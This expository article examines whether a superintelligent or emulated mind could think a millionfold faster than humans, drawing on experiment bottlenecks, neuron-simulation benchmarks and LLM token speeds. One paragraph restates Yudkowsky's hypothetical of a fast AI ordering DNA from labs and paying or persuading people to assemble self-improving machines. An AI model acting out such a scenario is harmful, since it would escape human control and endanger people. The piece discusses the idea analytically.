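At a million times normal speed, the dog would live its thousand years in under nine hours and still be unable to read. Speed multiplies what a mind can already do, but some abilities may be out of reach however long the mind works. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog before speeding it up. He thought most speculation about superintelligence focused on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

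The dog example shows that speed and quality are different, but it is poor evidence about fast human minds. Unlike dogs, people can write down results, invent notations and build on earlier work, and human societies have achieved a great deal in a thousand years with roughly the same brains. A single fast mind would have to make such progress without the variety of a society. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks at a millionfold speedup is more than 57,000 years of thinking time.

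Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2014 between speed superintelligence and "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He argued that either could eventually build the other, so in the long run they could achieve the same things. This argument works only if the fast mind is already good enough to do AI research, so it doesn't apply to a sped-up dog, which couldn't rewire itself as a sped-up engineer might.

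### Waiting for experiments

A common objection is that thinking is only part of the work. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and a doctor has to wait to see whether the patient recovers. If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project, and the thinking becomes R times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) / R)

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
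|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting on the outside world, a mind a million times faster would finish only slightly sooner than one a thousand times faster. The disputed size of the speed ratio therefore matters mainly for work that needs almost no outside contact.

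Yudkowsky anticipated the objection and called it a failure of imagination. He argued that nothing in physics requires physical operations to take seconds, since molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less. A fast mind that could act only slowly would therefore look for the quickest way to build faster tools. In his example, the mind works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the contents of the vials. The proteins form a primitive machine that can follow instructions, and this machine builds better ones. He imagined that the first stage might take a week, or about 19,500 years of the fast mind's time.

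Laboratory work and couriers take up nearly all of that week, so a faster mind would not shorten it. The extra thinking time is meant to get the design right without the usual failed attempts. The disagreement is about how far thought can replace trial and error.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements could, sparing biologists many experiments. This is some evidence that a much better thinker might need fewer experiments than people do. But AlphaFold 2 still depended on experiments, because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out during the previous half-century. Predicting a shape is also easier than predicting what a new protein will do in a living cell.

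Simulation could replace some experiments, and Vinge based much of his case on it. He wrote that animals adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines would extend this advantage. But a mind running a million times faster would not speed up the other computers it uses. Waiting for a one-second simulation would feel like waiting 11.6 days, and a 5.7-gigahertz processor would seem to tick only 5,700 times per second. Simulations that are quick for people would seem very slow to the fast mind unless it could divide them among far more hardware.

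### What happened when part of research became faster

Scientists now have some experience of speeding up their thinking while the rest of their work stays the same. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of over 600 scientists. Respondents estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 45-hour week, that is equivalent to working about 18 percent faster.

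In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

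This is what the formula predicts, but the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. The scientists reported their own impressions, and the team recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. The new bottleneck includes checking as well as experimenting. Only the physical part supports the objection, because a faster mind could check a calculation faster but could not make a cell culture grow faster.

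Hall made the same distinction between fields. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but drug discovery has not sped up to a similar degree. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, said that robots can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

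Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on about 207,000 research sessions and used an economic model to estimate how far the acceleration could go under different assumptions about AI's abilities. In statistics and computer science, current abilities would roughly double research output, according to PyTorchKR's summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). If AI took over every non-physical step, output would rise by a factor of 15 or 16 at most. In the simple formula above, that ceiling corresponds to waiting for about 6.5 percent of the original time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that laboratory work limits the gains further in biology and chemistry.

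The figures of sixteen and a million could both be true, because a million is the proposed speed of the thinking and sixteen describes the output of a field as people organise it today. Researchers with much faster minds would presumably choose other projects. They could run many experiments in parallel, or move to questions that need few experiments. Running experiments in parallel raises throughput but doesn't shorten any one of them. Even if a thousand laboratories tested a thousand drugs at once, it would still take five years to learn whether one drug keeps patients alive for five years.

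Other people would slow a fast mind down in the same way. At a millionfold speedup, one minute of someone speaking would feel like nearly two years. Bostrom expected such minds to deal mostly with one another and to prefer digital work to physical work. Distance would still delay them, because a signal at the speed of light takes 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, or 18.5 hours of the fast mind's time. He therefore thought that fast minds working as a team might choose computers in the same building. Even so, a drug they designed would still need human volunteers and a regulator's approval.

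## How fast simulated and electronic neurons have run

In 2013 a Japanese supercomputer with 82,944 processors simulated a large network of neurons, running 2,400 times slower than a real network. Its processors ran at 2 gigahertz, the same clock rate Bostrom used when he estimated that processors are ten million times faster than neurons.

The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, an acceleration factor of 1/2,400, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). The simulation used about a petabyte of memory, and the computer draws roughly 13 megawatts at full load. The team connected the neurons randomly because it wanted to test its software and the computer, not to learn about the brain. Medical Xpress (2013) pointed out that the simulation was slow even though electronic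 devices switch much faster than neurons.

K's transistors did not limit its speed. A survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a later run on 63,504 of the same processors, with 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. It took 322 seconds per simulated second, seven times faster than the earlier run, with more than three times as many neurons. The chance of a connection in this network depended on the distance between neurons, which makes it easier to keep connected neurons on the same or nearby processors.

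### One square millimetre of cortex

Researchers compare machines more fairly by running the same network on all of them. The usual choice is a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The model reduces each neuron to a single leaking voltage with a firing threshold. It omits dendrites and learning, but a program still has to update every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time.

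*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up simulations of this "microcircuit". At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. The power figures below are calculated from the paper's values for energy per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse) and the model's 960 million events per simulated second.

| Year | Machine | Acceleration factor | Power |
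|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 0.2 kW |
| 2018 | 12 computers with Intel processors | 0.4 | 3.9 kW |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.6 kW |
| 2021 | One Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card | 1.4 | Not measured |
| 2021 | Two computers with AMD processors | 1.9 | 0.9 kW |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 programmable chips | 4 | 1.1 kW or more |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 3.7 | 0.3 kW |
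| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips | 20 | 0.9 kW |

SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, is a neuromorphic computer, meaning that its organisation is modelled on the brain's. It has many small, slow processors connected by a network designed to carry spikes. It was designed to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. The microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the simulation in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* had to run 20 times slower than real time. A year later, in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) divided the work differently, with only about seven neurons on each processor core, and simulated 10 seconds of activity in 10 seconds on the same kind of chip.

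Ordinary processors soon caught up. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) simulated a network of neurons faster than real time on a single computer with 128 cores, and found that memory was slowing the simulation. Each group of four cores shares a small, fast memory called a cache. When the team spread the work so that active cores shared caches only when they had to, the simulation sped up steadily as they added cores, up to 32, then suddenly slowed at the 33rd, the first that had to share. Doubling the hardware with a second computer made the simulation only about a quarter faster.

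The two fastest digital machines use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. In tests described in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, more complicated neuron models slowed IBM's machine by no more than a few percent, so arithmetic evidently did not limit its speed. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, reached 20 times real-time speed with a cluster designed around communication. At that speed, the cluster has 5 microseconds per time step to update every neuron and exchange the spikes. Senk and colleagues note that programs on ordinary computers need longer than that for communication alone.

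The microcircuit doesn't perform any task, although simulating it at twenty times real time is impressive engineering. It produces irregular background activity, and a simulation passes if its firing statistics match the reference data. A mathematical theory of average activity can predict the most important of these statistics without simulating any neurons. Simulating the microcircuit on neuroAIx uses about 46 joules per simulated second, more than a million times what 80,000 neurons in a brain would use.

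### Whole fly brains

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes the microcircuit as a benchmark rather than the nervous system of an actual animal. The wiring map of the fruit fly's brain now gives researchers a real nervous system to simulate.

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted all 140,000 neurons of the fruit fly's brain onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which keep memory beside each of their small processors. They merged the brain's 50 million synapses into 15 million connections, one for each connected pair of neurons, and stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. Simulating one second of activity took 54 milliseconds, 19 times faster than real time. With coarser time steps of 1 millisecond, it took 12 milliseconds, 81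 times faster.

Those speeds depend on a nearly silent brain. Only about 0.3 percent of the neurons were active in the sugar test, and the average across the whole brain was 0.1 spikes per second. The team then made every neuron fire at a set rate, still with 0.1-millisecond steps:

| Average firing rate | Time per simulated second | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 0.19 s | 5.3 |
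| 1 per second | 0.28 s | 3.6 |
| 5 per second | 0.95 s | 1.1 |
| 10 per second | 1.75 s | 0.6 |
| 40 per second | 5.79 s | 0.2 |

Each additional spike per second per neuron adds about 0.14 seconds, so at all but the lowest firing rates the chips spend most of their time delivering spikes. A real brain doesn't slow down in this way when it becomes more active.

In *FPGAFly* (October 2026), Ye ran a larger network, modelled on a male fly's brain and nerve cord, on a single cheap FPGA. The network has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. The chip took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, or 1.15 times real-time speed, although a continuous all-white image slowed it to 108 milliseconds. To test the network, Ye fed images of handwritten digits into its visual neurons and trained a simple program to identify each digit from the activity of 554 other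 neurons. The program was right 87 percent of the time. A similarly simple program can do at least as well using the pixels directly, so the result shows that information passes through the network, but not that the simulated brain helps to recognise digits.

### Where the speed goes

Ye's figures show why a simulation on a fast chip runs at roughly the speed of a fly. The chip's clock ticks 80 million times per second, or 8,000 times in each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation. If each step took one tick, the simulation would run 8,000 times faster than the fly.

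But the chip has circuits for updating only 42 neurons at a time, and all 166,700 have to share them. Even if each batch takes a single tick, a step needs

166,700 ÷ 42 ≈ 4,000 ticks

which reduces the possible acceleration from 8,000 to 2. Delivering the spikes and related work take most of the other 3,000 or so ticks, and the factor falls to 1.15.

Delivery is slow because one spike causes many separate changes. The best-connected neuron in Ye's network has 11,200 outgoing connections. The chip's seven processing units each need four or five ticks to apply one incoming signal, so a spike from this neuron takes about 7,000 ticks, nearly the whole step, even if the units share the work equally. In an animal, the branches of the axon carry the pulse to all its targets in parallel.

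The chip also has to store the neurons' states itself, because external memory is too slow. Each state took 41 bits, and reading and writing all of them 10,000 times per simulated second requires about 17 gigabytes per second. The external memory can supply only 2.56 gigabytes per second. Ye therefore compressed each state to 24 bits so that they would all fit on the chip. This changed the exact timing of most spikes but left the overall activity nearly the same.

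A supercomputer faces the same problems on a larger scale. Each of K's processors was responsible for about 21,000 neurons and 125 million synapses. If every neuron fired once per second and each synapse needed a separate 100-nanosecond trip to main memory, a processor handling them one at a time would need 12.5 seconds per simulated second. Its eight cores could share that work, but sorting spikes was harder to share. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in older simulation programs, every process received the spikes of every neuron and had to find the few that mattered to it. A neuron with 6,000 synapses can have targets on at most 7 percent of K's processors, so at least 93 percent of them would have received each spike unnecessarily. At 100 nanoseconds per check, sorting through 1.73 billion spikes takes 173 seconds.

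Sending only the relevant spikes creates a different difficulty, because the messages are too small to use network links efficiently. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message is 357 bytes and would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Efficient use requires messages of several kilobytes. Steve Furber, who led the design of SpiNNaker, told Scientific American that the connections in conventional supercomputers are "much less well suited to real-time brain modeling".

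### Mouse cortex and human-sized networks

The largest simulations are mostly much slower than real time, but size alone doesn't determine their speed.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-sized cerebellum, 2019 | 1 billion | Not given | Shoubu, 1,280 processors | 1.3 |
| Human brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 |
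| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 computers | 1/32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 computers | Not stated |

In 2019, a simulation of a cerebellum with a billion neurons ran slightly faster than real time. The cerebellum's regular, repeating structure and the simulation's coarse time steps of 1 millisecond helped make this speed possible.

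Lu and colleagues used brain scans to set the number of neurons and the connections in each small region of a human-sized network. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate at an average of 7 spikes per second, and 119 seconds at 30. They concluded that memory access and communication limited the simulation's speed, not calculation. After they adjusted the model to fit scans of a person judging images, its activity had a correlation above 0.65 with the person's. This measures fit and doesn't mean the simulation could see.

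The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each one. Its neurons are branching trees with hundreds of connected compartments, each with its own voltage. As a result, Fugaku, which draws about 30 megawatts, simulated only about 60 neurons on each of its computers. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that such detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also said the model lacks plasticity (changes in the connections), chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and detailed input from the senses.

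Feng and colleagues' simulation is the largest of all. It ran on LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't state how much brain activity this covered. They report that it ran at 24 million billion arithmetic operations per second, which is 1.1 percent of the peak rate of the computers it used.

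To save memory, the program can recreate a synapse from a random-number formula whenever a spike must pass through it, instead of storing it. With other savings, this cut memory use to 22 percent in a smaller test. Recreating synapses works only because they never change and their details are random. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store every connection, and a copy that learned would also have to keep rewriting them.

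### Analogue neurons at 10,000 times normal speed

BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, avoids most of these delays by giving every neuron and synapse its own circuit. The circuit's voltage leaks and rises as a neuron's does, rather than being calculated step by step. It changes much faster than a neuron's because a small capacitor charges and discharges quickly. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the designers chose transistors and capacitors whose time constants are about 10,000 times shorter than a neuron's. A membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds becomes 1 microsecond. All the circuits work at once, so a larger network runs as fast as a small one.

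The first version has 384 chips on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres across, with up to 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used it to run a version of the microcircuit for more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes, on at most 2 kilowatts of power.

Fitting the network onto the wafer required reducing it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of the neurons and less than a hundredth of the synapses, because neurons with many inputs use several circuits each and the wafer has a limited number of routes between them. The acceleration factor is 500 times that of neuroAIx, but most of the difference comes from running a much smaller network, since the wafer handles only 8.5 times as many synaptic events per second (162 billion against 19 billion).

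The factor of 10,000 also excludes the time spent setting up the experiment and reading the results. The wafer simulates ten seconds of activity in a millisecond, but loading new settings and running the experiment takes about 10 seconds in total, so for short experiments the whole process is no faster than real time. At high firing rates, the team could record only 30 neurons because the spikes came too quickly to send off the wafer. A mind on such hardware would have a similar problem with its senses and speech.

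*Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* describes training a layered network on the wafer to recognise handwritten digits. The second generation, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster than biology and has small built-in processors that can change the synapses during a run. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it in five experiments. One BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons, compared with 302 in a roundworm.

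### Superconducting synapses at 100 gigahertz

The fastest artificial synapses so far are not part of a network. In 2018 Michael Schneider and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, built them from Josephson junctions, pairs of superconductors with a thin barrier between them. When the current through a junction passes a critical value, the junction emits a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds. The team put magnetic clusters of manganese in the barrier, and aligning the clusters changes the critical current, which serves as the strength of the connection. Each pulse used less than an attojoule, compared with an estimated 10,000 attojoules for a synaptic event in the brain.

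The junction's natural frequency of oscillation, 100 gigahertz, limits how quickly it can respond. It is not a firing rate measured in a working circuit, though accounts of this work sometimes say that the synapses fire more than 100 billion times per second, 500 million times Bostrom's figure for a neuron. NIST's researchers only simulated a larger system, and the experiments and simulations in the follow-up, *Synaptic weighting in single flux quantum neuromorphic computing*, still involve single synapses. A network that classifies nine-pixel images exists only as a separate simulation.

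A large network would probably have to run much more slowly than its junctions, because signals take time to cross it. At 100 gigahertz, one oscillation lasts 10 picoseconds, in which a signal travels about 1.5 millimetres. Engineers can put about a million junctions on a square centimetre, so a square 1.5 millimetres wide holds around 20,000, enough for perhaps 20 neurons with 1,000 inputs each. Denser circuits would fit more neurons into that square. The junctions also need cooling to within a few degrees of absolute zero.

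### Limits of cost and limits of physics

Most of what slows these machines down is cost. When neurons have to share a processor, buying more processors speeds up the simulation until communication between them limits its speed. Feng and colleagues reached that point with a network half the size of a human brain. When they doubled the number of computers from 9,216 to 18,432, the simulation ran only about 1.5 times faster.

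Communication is partly a matter of cost too. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop between LineShine's computers. A microcircuit on such a network, exchanging spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, could not run faster than

100 microseconds ÷ 1.07 microseconds ≈ 93

times real time, even if the calculations took no time at all. Exchanging spikes only once every 1.4 milliseconds, the average spike-to-spike delay, would raise the limit to about 1,300. But a signal needs only about 70 nanoseconds to cross 10 metres of cable. The rest of the microsecond goes mostly on electronics that pack, route and unpack the message, and engineers could shorten it.

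Signal delay limits how far apart the parts of an electronic brain can be, but at 10,000 times normal speed they can be a hundred times farther apart than at Drexler's million. Signals between distant brain regions have 2 to 3 microseconds to arrive, long enough to cross at least 300 metres of cable. A machine with 86 trillion synapses would need two million BrainScaleS wafers and 4 gigawatts, assuming that every synapse circuit was usable. With supporting electronics, each wafer takes up a third of a cubic metre, so together they would fill a cube less than 90 metres wide. Signals between distant regions would therefore arrive in time, though neighbouring neurons would have to be within about 20 metres of each other. Such a machine would be extremely expensive, but the speed of light doesn't rule it out. At a million times normal speed, signals would arrive too late however these wafers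 were arranged.

Energy is a more serious obstacle than the earlier estimates in this story suggested. neuroAIx uses 48,000 picojoules per synaptic event, against 1.4 for an H100's multiplication and addition, because it also has to find the synapse in memory and deliver the spike. At that rate, a human-sized network running a million times faster than a brain would need

8.6 × 10¹³ events × 1,000,000 × 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ joules ≈ 4 × 10¹² watts

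or 4 terawatts, more than the world's average electricity supply. Drexler's imagined device was to do the same on 15 megawatts. The thermodynamic minimum is still trillions of times lower than neuroAIx's figure, so this too is a limit of present machines and not of physics.

### How far this tests the millionfold claim

In every large digital simulation so far, sharing processors, delivering spikes and waiting for memory have used up nearly all the time that fast switches save, and usually more than all of it. Converting a ratio of clock rates directly into a speed of thought therefore overestimates that speed, and for a machine like K it did so by a factor of 24 billion.

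BrainScaleS is the best evidence on the other side, because it runs thousands of connected electronic neurons 10,000 times faster than biological ones, using 180-nanometre technology that dates from 1999. Nobody has run a brain-like network of comparable size a million times faster than biology, and few have had a reason to try. Robots need networks that run in real time. According to *Building on models*, neuroscientists asked the builders of neuroAIx for faster simulations so that they could study slow changes in synapses and test many settings. A factor of 100 or 1,000 would already be very useful for that. Neuroscientists also want to alter their models and observe every neuron, both of which slow the simulation. A machine designed only to run one fixed brain as fast as possible might do far better than any of these systems.

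Nobody has used these machines to test whether a fast copy of a brain would think. The human-sized networks have roughly as many neurons as a human brain, but their individual connections come from statistics, because nobody has mapped a human brain's wiring. The fly networks have real wiring but simplified neurons. Learning at high speed is also largely untested outside small chips such as BrainScaleS-2. The microcircuit that ran through a simulated year in 53 minutes had fixed synapses, and its firing was much the same at the end as at the start.

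## The dispute over clock speeds and AI thinking speed, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 people could time a working AI system directly, because language models, unlike simulated brains, had done useful thinking. Some writers still argued from clock rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2006 that a millionfold speedup was possible, gave a more cautious figure of 10,000 with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of superhuman AI. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, had argued against this kind of reasoning in 2024 by adding up the delays inside the chips that run language models.

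### An allowance of 1,000 operations

Yudkowsky and Soares start with transistors that switch billions of times per second and unusually fast neurons that spike a hundred times per second. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike. With a billion switches per second, this gives

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

Without the allowance, the ratio is ten million, the same as the Churchlands calculated in 2000. A hundred spikes per second is low for an unusually fast neuron, since Wang and colleagues measured an average of 338 in fast-spiking human cells. Using that rate would cut the result to about 3,000, though a chip with a 3-gigahertz clock would reverse most of that reduction.

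In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online notes to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the 1,000 operations happen one after another. They imagine hundreds of transistors that together represent the strength of one spike and change state 1,000 times in a row as the spike meets other signals along its route.

The notes leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how many transistors this takes, but that they would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand flips. The omission is large because combining inputs and determining whether to fire is most of what a neuron does, while a wire could carry the finished spike to the next cell.

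They present the figure in these notes as an illustration of what is physically possible. Another page on the book's website, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, treats it as a probable minimum. It states that superintelligences on existing hardware "would likely be able to think at least 10,000 times faster" than people, and gives this as a reason to expect new technology soon.

### Erdil's 20 milliseconds per token

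Erdil pointed out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that a chip does nothing useful in a single clock tick. His example was the A100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2020 with a top clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz. Reading from its nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Setting up each operation also takes time. As a result, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, for any matrix multiplication, the operation that computes all of a layer's weighted sums together. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip's arithmetic units busy takes about 100 microseconds.

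Erdil assumed a language model with 100 layers, each needing two matrix multiplications in sequence:

100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

The model can therefore write 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and each token takes 28 million clock ticks. Serving many users at once raises the chip's throughput but not this speed. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

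The bound depends on which of his two times is used. With 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, a token takes 0.9 milliseconds, and the model can write 1,100 tokens per second. Fifty tokens per second is the speed that makes full use of the chip's arithmetic units. An owner willing to leave most of them idle can run the model considerably faster, so the bound is mainly one of cost.

Erdil preferred to compare throughput. He assumed the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would be enough to run the language models of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But throughput measures the total work a brain does, not how soon a person reaches an answer. A brain cannot run a language model, and a person typing quickly produces about one word per second.

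### How far language models have passed the bound

Specialised chips exceeded the 50-token limit within months. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described a new service from the chipmaker Cerebras in *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024). The service ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens per second and the 8-billion-parameter version at 1,800. These models have fewer than 100 layers, so Erdil's formula would give them higher limits of about 62 and 156 tokens per second. Cerebras ran them at about 7 and 12 times those speeds.

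Most users in late 2026 still got speeds close to Erdil's figure. In early November, the ten highest-ranked entries on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* generated between 56 and 139 tokens per second. The leaderboard does not list the chips they ran on. vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models mostly on GPUs, reached 163 tokens per second for a single user with a 397-billion-parameter model. Its developers split the work eight ways and merged small operations so the chips had fewer to start.

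Three companies have reached much higher speeds with specialised hardware. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), Cerebras reports up to 750 tokens per second for one of OpenAI's leading models. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built one model into the circuits of a chip and measured over 17,000 tokens per second. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*.

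| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Multiple of Erdil's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten top-ranked entries, November 2026 | Various | 56–139 | 1.1–2.8 |
| vLLM, May 2026 | Qwen 3.5 397B | 163 | 3 |
| Cerebras, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | 9 |
| Cerebras, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 | 15 |
| Cerebras, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 | 36 |
| Groq 3 LPX, 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 69 |
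| Taalas HC1, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 340 |

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that the Groq figure came from a private prerelease system, while the competitors' figures came from publicly available services.

All three companies gained speed by storing the model's numbers close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. An H100, like the RTX 5090, has to reread them from separate memory chips for every token. Reading 70 billion one-byte numbers at about 3.35 terabytes per second takes 21 milliseconds, which gives about 48 tokens per second and happens to be close to Erdil's 50. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of fast memory on it, and passes tokens from wafer to wafer when a model is too big for one wafer.

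Nvidia spread 128 gigabytes of fast memory over the 256 chips of its rack. Dividing a layer among so many chips creates many small messages, and choosing a link, synchronising the two ends and resolving conflicts can take longer than sending the data. So Nvidia's software schedules every transfer in advance, to the clock tick, which lets a chip send a result without coordinating first. The chips also send results in 320-byte pieces as soon as they are ready.

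On coding problems the same rack generated a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and more than 5,500 on a fifth of them. The speed of a machine that follows a fixed schedule should not vary this much from text to text. The rack probably predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass, which works best when the text is predictable. If so, part of the gain came from reducing the serial depth per token, without making each step faster.

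Taalas removed the fetching altogether. As a result, the chip runs only the model built into it, although users can still make small adjustments to the model, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). The company also compressed the model's numbers to 3 and 6 bits, as Willison reported in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026), and this much compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The chip has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion numbers. Taalas got much of the benefit of an earlier proposal with far less silicon. A reader of Erdil's post had suggested giving every number in a model its own multiplier, and estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 would then need 310,000 times the silicon of an H100.

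At 17,000 tokens per second, the chip spends 59 microseconds on each token and 1.8 microseconds on each of the model's 32 layers. If a layer contains six weighted sums in sequence, as Sheffield and colleagues counted for a similar model, each sum takes about 0.3 microseconds. The 1.4 milliseconds between one neuron's spike and the next neuron's is about 4,600 times as long. So for a single step of a small network, existing hardware is within about a factor of two of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000.

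Speed is expensive on general-purpose chips. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster. It cost six times as much per token, based on the prices Willison listed for long inputs.

### What the thousand operations count

In late 2025 Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, asked on the forum LessWrong what was wrong with the passage in their book. One critic on social media had called the passage an "egregious error". Much of the disagreement was about whether the 1,000 operations were the total number or the number performed one after another.

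A chip's transistors switch simultaneously, so the total number of operations cannot be converted into a time as if they happened one after another. Doing so would make the allowance of 1,000 operations look far too small. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 multiplications, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains roughly 20,000 transistors. If each transistor switches once per multiplication, the total is 20 million operations, which would turn the 10,000-fold speedup into a twofold slowdown.

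Harms replied that only operations that must wait for one another limit the speed, which agrees with the book's notes. One defender took "transistor operations" to mean clock ticks. At 1 gigahertz, 1,000 ticks last a microsecond, long enough for a single multiplier to process a neuron's 1,000 inputs one at a time. If the phrase instead means transistor flips, 1,000 successive gate delays of 3.24 picoseconds each last about 3 nanoseconds, and the speedup rises to 3 million. That is still enough time to multiply all the inputs at once and add the results in a tree, which takes a chain of perhaps 200 gates.

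The slower of these designs would need one multiplier for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which takes as many transistors as 21,500 H100s. Storing 86 trillion connection strengths in fast on-chip memory, at one byte each, would take as many transistors as another 52,000 H100s. The largest AI data centres already contain more silicon than that. But the estimate leaves out the network that delivers the spikes, and delivering spikes has slowed most large brain simulations.

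Another participant tested the claim on a block of 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another. By this participant's estimate, one step of the block takes about 700 billion FLOP, which keeps an H100 busy for about a millisecond. Since the neurons themselves need about 10 milliseconds, the chip would be only ten times faster. The estimate multiplies two tables of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers, but a single step needs only one such table, the connection strengths, multiplied by a list of 7,000 activities:

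2 × 7,000 × 7,000 ≈ 0.1 billion FLOP

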